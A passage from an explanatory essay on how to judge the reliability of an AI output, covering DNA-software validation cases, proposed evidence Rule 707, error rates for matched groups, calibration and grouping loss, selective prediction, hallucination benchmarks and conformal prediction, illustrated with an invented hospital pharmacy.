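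Each laboratory also has to validate the software before using it on real cases, partly to find out which kinds of sample the software can handle in that laboratory. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In a third, *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds.

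This approach depends on laboratories setting limits, and Jin and colleagues found that some had not. They compared five STRmix validation reports from four US laboratories with a national standard, ASB 018. All five reports could pass on a lenient reading of the standard, but none used its recorded failures to rule out any type of sample. One New York report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The Maryland State Police found that the software wrongly included up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors. They concluded that it had performed "as expected", without having said what rate would be too high.

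None of the reports explained why its number of samples was sufficient. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure how well the software separated contributors from non-contributors, and a New York study used 40. Even if a certain kind of failure had occurred in none of Maryland's 17, it could still plausibly affect up to 16% of such mixtures.

Two of the laboratories also departed from casework conditions by giving the software the true number of contributors to each mixture. In casework, nobody knows that number, so the analyst has to estimate it. In a New York study that used analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed several true contributors. Tests that supply the true number therefore measure a better method than the one used to produce evidence for court.

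The reports may not be typical. Jin and colleagues could find only five in the public repository, though they expect that about 100 exist. Three predate the standard, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it. Two of the researchers also often testify in cases involving such software. But the findings show that a laboratory can truthfully say it has validated its software without knowing where the software stops being reliable.

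### Can a validation study replace an expert?

The same issue has divided commenters on proposed Rule 707, which covers AI evidence offered without an expert. The federal committee on evidence rules published its first draft for comment in August 2025. That draft applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence. After receiving comments, the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and wrote a longer explanatory note.

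The note in the May 2026 redraft, which Furman reproduces, is close to the forensic scientists' approach. Under the note, judges should consider whether the AI process has been validated in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand" and whether its training data represent the population involved. They should also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system.

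Some of the commenters who wanted validation tests to be enough argued that requiring an expert might become outdated if AI systems could one day validate themselves. Other commenters wanted an expert in every case. The redraft normally requires an expert, but its note gives "convincing validation tests and objective studies" with low error rates as an example of what might justify an exception.

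A good argument for relying on the tests is that nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reached a particular answer, so an expert may have little else to offer. The committee's note partly supports this argument. It advises judges to reject most AI processes that nobody can explain, but allows an expert to overcome the problem by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The studies then provide most of the evidence of reliability.

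An expert gives lawyers somebody to question. In its letter *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to discuss whether AI evidence that a judge has admitted can be properly tested at trial if no expert is available for cross-examination. The argument for having an expert seems the stronger one when the dispute is about relevance to the case. A validation report can show that a face-recognition program makes few mistakes on well-lit photographs. But if a defence lawyer points out that the photograph in this case came from a dark car park, a person has to respond. Someone who knows both the tests and the photograph can do that without understanding the inside of the network.

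Critics also disagree about whether the rule would help. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that the original text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Some commenters thought there was not yet a problem that needed a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

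In May, the committee postponed the redraft and planned for technology experts and lawyers to consider, at an October 2026 symposium, whether any rule was needed. Even if the committee goes ahead, any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

### The same questions about a model's output

People using AI models outside court can apply the three questions from Swofford and colleagues to an output without waiting for a rule, as this comparison with DNA software shows.

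| Question | DNA-mixture software | The pharmacy's model |
|---|---|---|
| What method produced the output? | Software version, laboratory equipment, analyst's estimate of the number of people | Model version, prompt, settings, tools, how staff prepare the input |
| How well does it separate the possibilities? | Ratios for known contributors and non-contributors | Flags and clearances for prescriptions with known status |
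| How relevant are the tests? | Number of people, smallest share, amount of DNA | Patient's age, drug, quality of the scan, difficulty |

The first row is easy to overlook because people tend to think of the model as the whole method. Suppose the pharmacists included each patient's weight in the trial prompts and connected the model to a drug database. If a colleague pastes a prescription into an ordinary chat window without either, the trial's error rates don't apply to the answer, even if the model is the same.

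The model may also differ from the one tested, because developers can change it without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same set of numbers in March and June 2023 and asked whether each was prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The pharmacists can guard against this by using a fixed version where the developer offers one, recording the version and prompt with each output, and regularly rerunning a set of prescriptions whose answers they know.

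The user can also be part of the method, like the DNA analyst who estimates the number of contributors. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave three language models written medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models for the same scenarios named one less than 35% of the time. They often left out important details or didn't take up what the model suggested. A patient who relied on the 95% figure would be using the accuracy rate of a different method, in which someone had already written a full and accurate description of the symptoms.

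The last row of the table requires error rates for different kinds of input. *Gender Shades* showed how much the error rates of face-classification programs can vary between groups of people. Error rates can vary even more with the difficulty of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took people more than about four hours. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but an average over easy and hard tasks is still a poor estimate of the error rate on either kind.

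Developers can build some of these limits into a system. In a 2020 study, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google followed Thai clinics that used an AI system to check photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The system rejected photographs that were too poor to grade reliably, which came to 21% of 1,838 in the first six months. This limited it to images it could handle, much as a court excludes a DNA result from an untested type of mixture. However, some patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to see a specialist.

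### A closer match means fewer tests

Each condition the pharmacists match leaves them with fewer relevant tests. Suppose they test the model on 1,000 scans and it misreads the dose on 20. Only 100 of the 1,000 scans are blurred, and the model misreads 2 of those.

| Scans | Misread | Measured error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| The 100 blurred ones | 2 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% |

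The interval extends the method behind the 3/n rule to tests with some errors. Its upper end is the true error rate at which the model would make the observed number of errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which it would make that number or more only 2.5% of the time. For example, if the true rate on blurred scans were 7.0%, the model would make two or fewer errors in 100 scans only 2.5% of the time.

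Both measured error rates are 2%, but the one for blurred scans comes from only 100 tests. If the pharmacy can tolerate an error rate of up to 5%, the 1,000 scans are good evidence that the model meets that standard on scans in general, but the evidence for blurred scans is inconclusive. Pharmacists who used the general figure for a blurred scan would be assuming that blur makes little difference, which 100 tests are too few to show.

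Choosing between a broad group of cases and a narrow one is known as the reference class problem. Which group gives the better estimate depends on how much their true error rates differ. If a model has a 2% error rate on scans in general and a true rate of 5% on blurred scans, an estimate from 100 blurred scans will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points through chance. The general rate is off by about 3 points because it describes a different group, and more tests on the same mixture of scans won't fix that. But if the true rate on blurred scans is only 3%, the general rate is off by about 1 point and the narrow estimate typically by about 1.7, so the broad group gives the better estimate.

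The pharmacists don't know the true rate, but they can combine the two sources. Suppose the model misreads 6 of 100 blurred scans and 2% of the others. They could count the 2% as 100 extra tests with 2 errors, which gives 8 errors in 200, or 4%. The right number of extra tests depends on how much error rates usually vary between types of scan. Using 100 makes sense if most types are expected to be within one or two percentage points of the average. If experience shows that they vary more than that, the general rate should get less weight. Counting it as 20 tests would raise the estimate to 5.3%.

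Combining sources can't make up for a group having almost no cases, and matching on just a few conditions can produce such a group. Three age bands, four types of drug and five levels of scan quality make 60 combinations. The pharmacy's original trial of 10,000 prescriptions would average 167 per combination, but its 100 dangerous prescriptions would average fewer than two. The pharmacists could therefore say almost nothing about how often the model misses an overdose in any one combination.

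Small groups also make it easy to find a misleadingly low error rate. If a model's true error rate is 2% everywhere and its developer divides 1,000 tests into 20 groups of 50, about seven of the groups will have no errors by luck. Someone who picks the group after seeing the results could present one of those seven as the group that matches the case. The pharmacists should therefore decide which conditions matter before they look at the error rates, and they should have a reason to think those conditions affect errors.

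Evaluators can sometimes get more tests by including items harder than the case at hand. For a slightly blurred scan, they can use tests on any scan at least as blurred, because an error rate from harder items is more likely to be too high than too low. This works only if people can rank the items by difficulty. DNA samples are easy to rank by the amount of DNA they contain, but fingerprint comparisons have no accepted measure of difficulty.

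It is often better to make new tests for the conditions of interest, as the voice researchers did. The pharmacists could take 300 safe prescriptions, change each dose to a tenfold overdose, and send them through the fax machine that produces the blurred scans. They would know every right answer in advance. If the model flagged all 300, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for blurred overdoses would be 1%, compared with 3% if it had caught all 100 dangerous prescriptions in the original trial. But that limit would apply to made-up overdoses, and a doctor's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

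## Can confidence scores pick out the wrong answers?

An error rate describes a group of outputs, even when the pharmacists choose a group that closely matches their case. Confidence scores might help them spot a particular wrong answer, because each output has its own score.

It can do that only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Much of the research on confidence scores is instead about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

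*P(correct | confidence = p) = p*

Researchers usually use the expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how far a model falls short of this. Suppose the pharmacists in the invented hospital ask a model 1,000 questions about whether two medicines can be taken together. The model gives each answer one of only four confidence levels, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
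|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 0 points |
| 99% | 400 | 380 | 95% | 4 points |

The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers at each level: 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6 percentage points, or 0.036. Real scores take many values, so researchers sort them into ranges and compare the average confidence in each range with the share of right answers.

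Despite the seemingly good ECE of 0.036, answers with a 99% score in the last row are wrong 1 time in 20. A pharmacist who trusts that score would expect 1 in 100 to be wrong. The gap is only 4 percentage points, but the error rate is five times what the pharmacist expects, and these are the answers people are most likely to act on without checking.

### What calibration leaves out

The model got 850 of the 1,000 questions right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 85%, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been zero. But those scores would have been useless for finding the 150 wrong answers, because every answer would have had the same score.

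Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 if all the scores are the same and 1 if they separate right and wrong answers perfectly. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.76.

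Calibration can also hide differences among answers with the same score. Suppose half of the answers given 90% confidence concern common drugs and are right 99% of the time, while the other half concern drugs for rare diseases and are right 81% of the time. The score is calibrated because 90% of the answers are right overall. But the pharmacist sees the same 90% for both kinds of drug, even though an answer about a rare-disease drug is 19 times as likely to be wrong as an answer about a common one.

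Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a starker example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated model could assign a 60% risk of cancer to everyone in a group when everyone in one half has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. *Beyond calibration* also criticizes the research literature for sometimes treating a calibrated score as the true probability for the individual.

They measure the hidden mixture with a quantity called grouping loss. It comes from splitting up the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

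*Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss*

For the answers scored at 90%, the Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.0900. The calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is the average squared distance between each group's true accuracy and the shared score, which is 0.09², or 0.0081. The other 0.0819 is irreducible, because it would remain even if the model had given the two groups their correct scores of 99% and 81%. Giving both groups the same score therefore accounts for only 9% of the Brier score, although one group's error rate is 19 times the other's. This means a model's Brier score can be close to the best possible even when its confidence scores badly mislead people about some cases.

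Measuring grouping loss exactly would require the true probability for every input, which nobody can observe. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead split the answers that share a score into regions of similar inputs and compare how often each region's answers are right. Differences between regions give a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the method misses variation within a region. They found grouping loss in existing image and language models, notably on data that differed from the models' training data.

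### Calibration for groups and individuals

If the pharmacists know that rare-disease drugs are a problem, they can calibrate the scores for those drugs separately. Multicalibration does this for a large collection of groups at once, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a protection against discrimination. For example, a lender could predict that every member of a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be calibrated for the community but unfair to the members who are more likely to repay. Multicalibration would prevent this if the collection includes a group made up of those members.

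The method looks for a group in which the scores at some level are too high or too low by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts those scores to match the data, then repeats the search. Fixing one group can disturb another that overlaps it, but each fix lowers the average squared error, so the process has to end.

A computer must be able to identify the groups from the recorded data, and the groups can't be too small. In the simplest version of the analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which they improve on, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of labelled examples that guarantees success, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. Calibration in every possible subgroup isn't feasible, because it would essentially require perfect predictions. The pharmacist with a child's blurred methotrexate prescription could therefore benefit from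 multicalibration over age, drug and scan quality, but not if the cause of trouble is something that nobody recorded.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, studied forecasts of a quantity, such as the level of a drug in a patient's blood. They proved that no test on a finite amount of data can confirm that an ordinary forecaster is calibrated for each individual. The data contain each patient at most once, with one outcome. So for any test the forecaster passes, there is another possible state of the world in which its forecasts are badly wrong for individuals and it would pass at least as often.

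They also showed that individual calibration becomes possible if the forecaster randomises its forecasts. But worthless forecasts can also meet this standard. Suppose a forecaster has to give a median, a level that the patient's true level should fall below half the time. It could toss a coin and name either an impossibly high number or an impossibly low one. The true level would be below the stated median exactly half the time for every patient. Zhao, Ma and Ermon therefore also train their forecasters to stay close to the true value. Randomising helps to prevent forecasts that are always too high for one group and too low for another, which is useful to a bank or a hospital, but a patient still can't tell from it how far to trust their own forecast.

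### When equally good models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give very different probabilities for the same person. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, ask how anyone could justify denying a prisoner parole based on one model if an equally accurate model would have favoured release.

They answer that a large disagreement between two models always makes it possible to improve at least one of them. Suppose two models estimate the chance that each of 10,000 prescriptions is dangerous. The models have the same average squared error overall, but on one set of 1,000 prescriptions model A gives 10% and model B gives 30%. Pharmacists check that set by hand and find that 280 are dangerous. Model A's estimates for the set are clearly too low, so the pharmacists raise them by 18 points. This lowers its average squared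 error by 0.18², or 0.032, on those prescriptions and by 0.0032 overall.

Roth and colleagues prove that whenever two models disagree substantially about many people, one can find a large group on which their average predictions also differ. Data on that group will show that at least one model is wrong. Correcting that model reduces its squared error, which can't fall below zero, so repeated corrections soon bring the two models to agree about nearly everyone.

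The process guarantees agreement, but it doesn't guarantee that the agreed probabilities are true. Roth and colleagues compare a world where the chance of rain is 50% every day with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, the true probability for each day is 0% or 100%, but we can't tell from weather records alone which world we are in. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day would agree in either world, even though 50% is the true probability only in the first.

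A small disagreement between models can also matter. If one model estimates a 49% chance of danger and another estimates 51%, a pharmacy that stops every prescription above 50% would treat the patient differently depending on which model it used. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best action as well as on the probability.

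The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. Because there are few people like him, they suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt. This advice is sensible for a single output too. A pharmacist with two models and one prescription can't run the whole process, but a large disagreement is a good reason to check by hand, though agreement is harder to interpret.

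### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model can produce a confidence score in several ways. The simplest is to ask it for a number along with its answer.

Another way to get a confidence score is to use the probabilities the model computes while writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If one token in the answer had a very low probability, the answer may be unreliable. But these probabilities are for particular words, so a correct answer that could be worded in ten ways may get a low probability for each wording.

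Researchers also run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) calls this consistency, a property of several outputs, and reserves "confidence" for a property of one. The distinction matters because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Repeated runs also take a lot of computation if each answer involves thousands of tokens of reasoning.

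Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. This requires access to that activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten methods of estimating confidence on six open reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The models were of modest size, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, and answered nearly 62,000 questions from medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. After dropping failed outputs, the researchers had 347,496 answers with their reasoning. They marked multiple-choice answers automatically and had another language model mark the rest. They trained the estimators on 10,000 of the questions and tested them on separate sets.

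| Method | AUROC | ECE | Wrong answers labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 14% |
| Classifier reads the whole reasoning as text | 0.672 | 0.160 | 29% |
| Same classifier, plus the structure of the steps | 0.670 | 0.148 | 28% |
| Graph-based method using earlier confidence signals | 0.651 | 0.174 | 52% |

The second row has the best AUROC in the study, and the third has the best ECE. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the method in the second row would still score the right one higher only about two-thirds of the time. The models' own stated confidence was off by an average of 28 percentage points and identified only about one wrong answer in seven. On a set of medical exam questions, the scores from nearly all the methods hardly tracked accuracy.

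Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between separating right answers from wrong ones and being calibrated. Their results only weakly support this, since the best-calibrated method separated answers almost exactly as well as the best separator did. The more important finding seems to be that even the best method they tested did not separate answers well. This may not hold for larger models or for agreement among repeated answers, which they left out because of its cost.

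A confidence score that works for one model may not work for a closely related one. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, trained three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 on two tasks. In one, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The confidence scores came from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer.

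| Llama-2 size | Sentence task: accuracy | Sentence task: ECE | Question task: accuracy | Question task: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 91.1% | 0.110 | 92.3% | 0.005 |
| 13 billion | 88.3% | 0.055 | 89.1% | 0.017 |
| 7 billion | 85.5% | 0.013 | 89.0% | 0.014 |

The largest model was the worst calibrated on the first task and the best calibrated on the second. All three models were underconfident on the first task and overconfident on the second, so a user who learned to adjust for the error on one task would have made the error on the other worse.

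When Rai and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the two smaller ones averaged about 99% on both tasks. Nearly all of the smallest model's scores were above 90%, though it was wrong on 11% to 15% of the questions. Its scores were therefore close to constant, as well as much too high. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better, but anyone who switches to a smaller, cheaper version of a model should test the confidence scores again.

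### Declining the doubtful questions

A confidence score lets a model, or the person using it, decline some questions and accept the rest. This approach is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. The pharmacists can work out both from their 1,000 questions about pairs of medicines.

| Accept answers with confidence of | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Risk |
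|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 100% | 150 | 15.0% |
| 80% or more | 90% | 100 | 11.1% |
| 90% or more | 70% | 50 | 7.1% |
| 99% | 40% | 20 | 5.0% |

The scores are useful, since accepting only the most confident answers cuts the error rate by two-thirds. But the pharmacists then have to answer 600 of the 1,000 questions themselves, including 470 that the model got right. If the scores had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, declining 150 questions would have removed every error.

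Better calibration would not change this table. The pharmacists could replace the model's 99% with 95%, its 80% with 75% and its 60% with 50%, which would make the scores perfectly calibrated on this data. But the order of the answers would stay the same, so at any given coverage the pharmacists would accept the same answers and make the same errors. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, Rabanser (2025) makes the general point that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

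Calibration does help in choosing a cutoff. Suppose a pharmacist wants to accept only answers with at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Going by the original scores, the pharmacist would accept the 400 answers scored at 99%. The corrected scores show that answers at every confidence level have more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

Rabanser also shows that people can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could artificially lower its model's confidence in its predictions for applicants from one district and then decline to give them a decision. An outsider who checked only the accuracy of the answers would miss this.

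### How often do models guess?

When a chatbot answers "I don't know", it is giving a confidence score with only two levels. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how well leading models use this option with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

*wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

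or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the lowest rate of the models tested, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported an improvement in OpenAI's models, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October, so the 51% and the 59% are not directly comparable.

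The rate leaves out all the questions a model gets right, so 59% is not the chance that an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong. Two invented models, each asked 100 questions, show how much this matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Declined | 8 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 13% | 13% |

Model A guesses six times as often as the other model when it doesn't know the answer, but an answer from either model has the same 13% risk of being wrong. A model that knows little can also get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%.

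The benchmark's leading model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, resembles model A. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is then a little under 60%, and about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong.

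The hallucination rate is still useful to someone who knows a question is hard. If the pharmacist asks about a drug so obscure that the model probably doesn't know the answer, a model with a rate of 4% will nearly always decline to answer, while one with a rate of 59% will more often than not make something up.

### Predicting failure from the question

Knowing in advance that a model will fail on a question would save time. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to predict failure from the question alone. They had small open models attempt each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then checked whether each method could predict which questions were solvable.

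The predictions were scored with macro-F1. For solvable and unsolvable questions separately, this metric combines the share of those questions a method identifies with how often it is right when it predicts that class, then averages the two results. A method that calls every question solvable therefore scores badly, even if most are. On two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, small probes and add-on modules that leave the model itself unchanged scored 0.62 to 0.73 on mathematics and 0.51 to 0.56 on science. Training the whole model to assess itself, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions, raised the scores to 0.84 to 0.85 on mathematics and 0.66 to 0.67 on science.

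When Yang and colleagues instead trained the models to copy the labels "solve" and "delegate", the models kept on average only a third of their original ability at mathematics. Training on written explanations as well did less damage, but one such model's scores were again right on average and poor at separating the questions it could solve from those it couldn't. It predicted that it could solve 82.4% of the questions, and the true figure was 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its individual predictions were right, slightly fewer than if it had always predicted success.

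Using the model's actual answers also helps. On mathematics with one Qwen3 model, untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. A score based on the least probable token in one answer reached 0.76, and agreement among five answers reached 0.78. The trained self-assessment reached 0.80 in that comparison without producing an answer, so its main advantage over the answer-based methods was that it needed less computation.

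The label "solvable" gives little assurance to someone relying on one answer. A mathematics question that a model gets right once in five attempts counts as solvable, although any one answer to it is probably wrong. These labels are more useful to a company deciding whether to send a question to a more expensive model than to a pharmacist deciding whether to act on an answer.

When failures are rare, most warnings will be false, as most of the pharmacy model's flags were. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of a model's failures and gives a false warning on 10% of its successes. If the model fails on 20 of 1,000 questions, 98 of the 114 warnings will be false. The predictor is still useful, because the error rate among questions without a warning is about 0.5%, compared with 2% overall, and people need to check only 11% of the questions. But people may start to ignore warnings that are usually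 wrong.

### Scores on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores are most valuable on unusual cases, where people have the least other evidence, but they are also hardest to trust there. The earlier example of answers scored at 90% shows one reason. Those scores were calibrated because half the answers concerned common drugs (99% right) and half concerned drugs for rare diseases (81% right). If the hospital opens a clinic for rare diseases and those drugs come to make up nine-tenths of the answers at that score, only 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 81%, or about 83%, will be right, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of drug hasn't changed. Calibration that depends on a particular mix of cases fails when the mix changes, and grouping loss measures how exposed a model is to this.

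New kinds of input can also change how well the signals predict errors. Ermilova and colleagues trained detectors to spot wrong answers in short programming tasks, mathematics problems and medical questions. The detectors combined token probabilities with a measure of how closely a small model's internal activity resembled its activity when it agreed with a larger model. Some detectors also worked in fields they had not been trained on, but the results were uneven, and a detector that transfers from one field to another may not transfer in the opposite direction. More encouragingly, Yang and colleagues report that the self-assessment they trained carried over to the unfamiliar datasets they tried, though exam questions differ greatly from a hospital's prescriptions.

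A confidence score can't be used to prove its own reliability on a new kind of input, because the score itself could be wrong there. The pharmacists can check it only against answers they have verified on inputs of that kind. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300 answers from the new clinic, all scored at 99% and all correct, to support a claim that such answers are wrong no more than 1% of the time.

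## What does a conformal guarantee promise about one case?

A confidence score can be wrong without anyone noticing. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 1999, uses such scores to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. A mathematical proof guarantees this rate for any model, good or bad. But the rate is an average, so a pharmacist with one prescription needs to know what it averages over.

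### From scores to a set of answers

Suppose the invented hospital's model reads drug names from scans of handwritten prescriptions and gives each drug on the hospital's list a probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the four steps of split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method.

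1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the input. A simple one is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Collect N scans whose true drug is known and which played no part in training the model. This is the calibration set. Calculate the score of the true drug for each scan.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and sort the N scores. The threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
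4. For a new scan, keep every drug whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new scan contains every drug to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives methotrexate 60%, metolazone (a drug for fluid retention) 25%, and every other drug less than 5%, the set is methotrexate and metolazone. If a clearer scan gives methotrexate 97%, the set is methotrexate alone. If the writing is so bad that ten drugs get 10% each, none of them reaches 15% and the set is empty.

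Other scores avoid that odd result. One adds up the model's probabilities from the likeliest drug down to the true one, so a doubtful scan tends to produce a long list. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to leave out the right answer more often than the chosen error rate in hard groups of cases and less often in easy ones.

### Why the right answer is in the set 90% of the time

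The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration scans and the new one are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, so any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. The assumption holds, for example, if all 100 are a random sample from the same stream of prescriptions.

The true drug on the new scan also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. With the 99 calibration scores, that makes 100. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set includes the true drug if its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100. The probability that the set includes the true drug is therefore 90/100.

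For other values of N and α, if k is the rank of the threshold,

*P(right answer is in the set) = k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − α*

Rounding up adds less than 1/(N + 1) to the target rate, and ties can only increase the probability. If k is larger than N, there is no kth calibration score, and the set has to include every answer. A 99% rate therefore requires at least 99 calibration examples before the set can exclude any answer, and a 99.9% rate requires at least 999.

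The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, though its sets may be very large. An extreme example is a program that ignores the scan, returning the hospital's whole drug list with 90% probability and an empty list otherwise. Its sets are useless, even though they contain the right drug exactly 90% of the time.

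Exchangeability fails if the model has seen the calibration examples in training. Its scores on them would be better than on new cases, so the threshold would be too low and the sets too small. This is a risk for anyone who calibrates a language model on a public benchmark.

### What the 90% averages over

Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the right answer. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of scans are easy to read, with 95% coverage, and 20% are hard, with 70% coverage. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But a pharmacist with a hard scan has a 30% chance of getting a set without the right drug.

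*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Those younger patients would not benefit from the high accuracy of older patients' ranges.

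The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the pharmacists might have collected. If their 99 scans were unusually easy, the threshold will be too low for every prescription they process afterwards. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that when scores are continuous, the coverage obtained from one calibration set follows a beta distribution, here Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. The pharmacists' true coverage has a 46% chance of being below 90% and a 6% chance of being below 85%.

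More calibration data reduces this variation. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. The pharmacists could also keep their 99 scans and set the threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The chance that their true coverage is below 90% would then fall to 2.5%, but the sets would be larger.

Checking the coverage afterwards adds more noise, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If the pharmacists calibrated on 99 scans and then tested the sets on 100 others, the measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a result of 86% would not suggest they had made a mistake.

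### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

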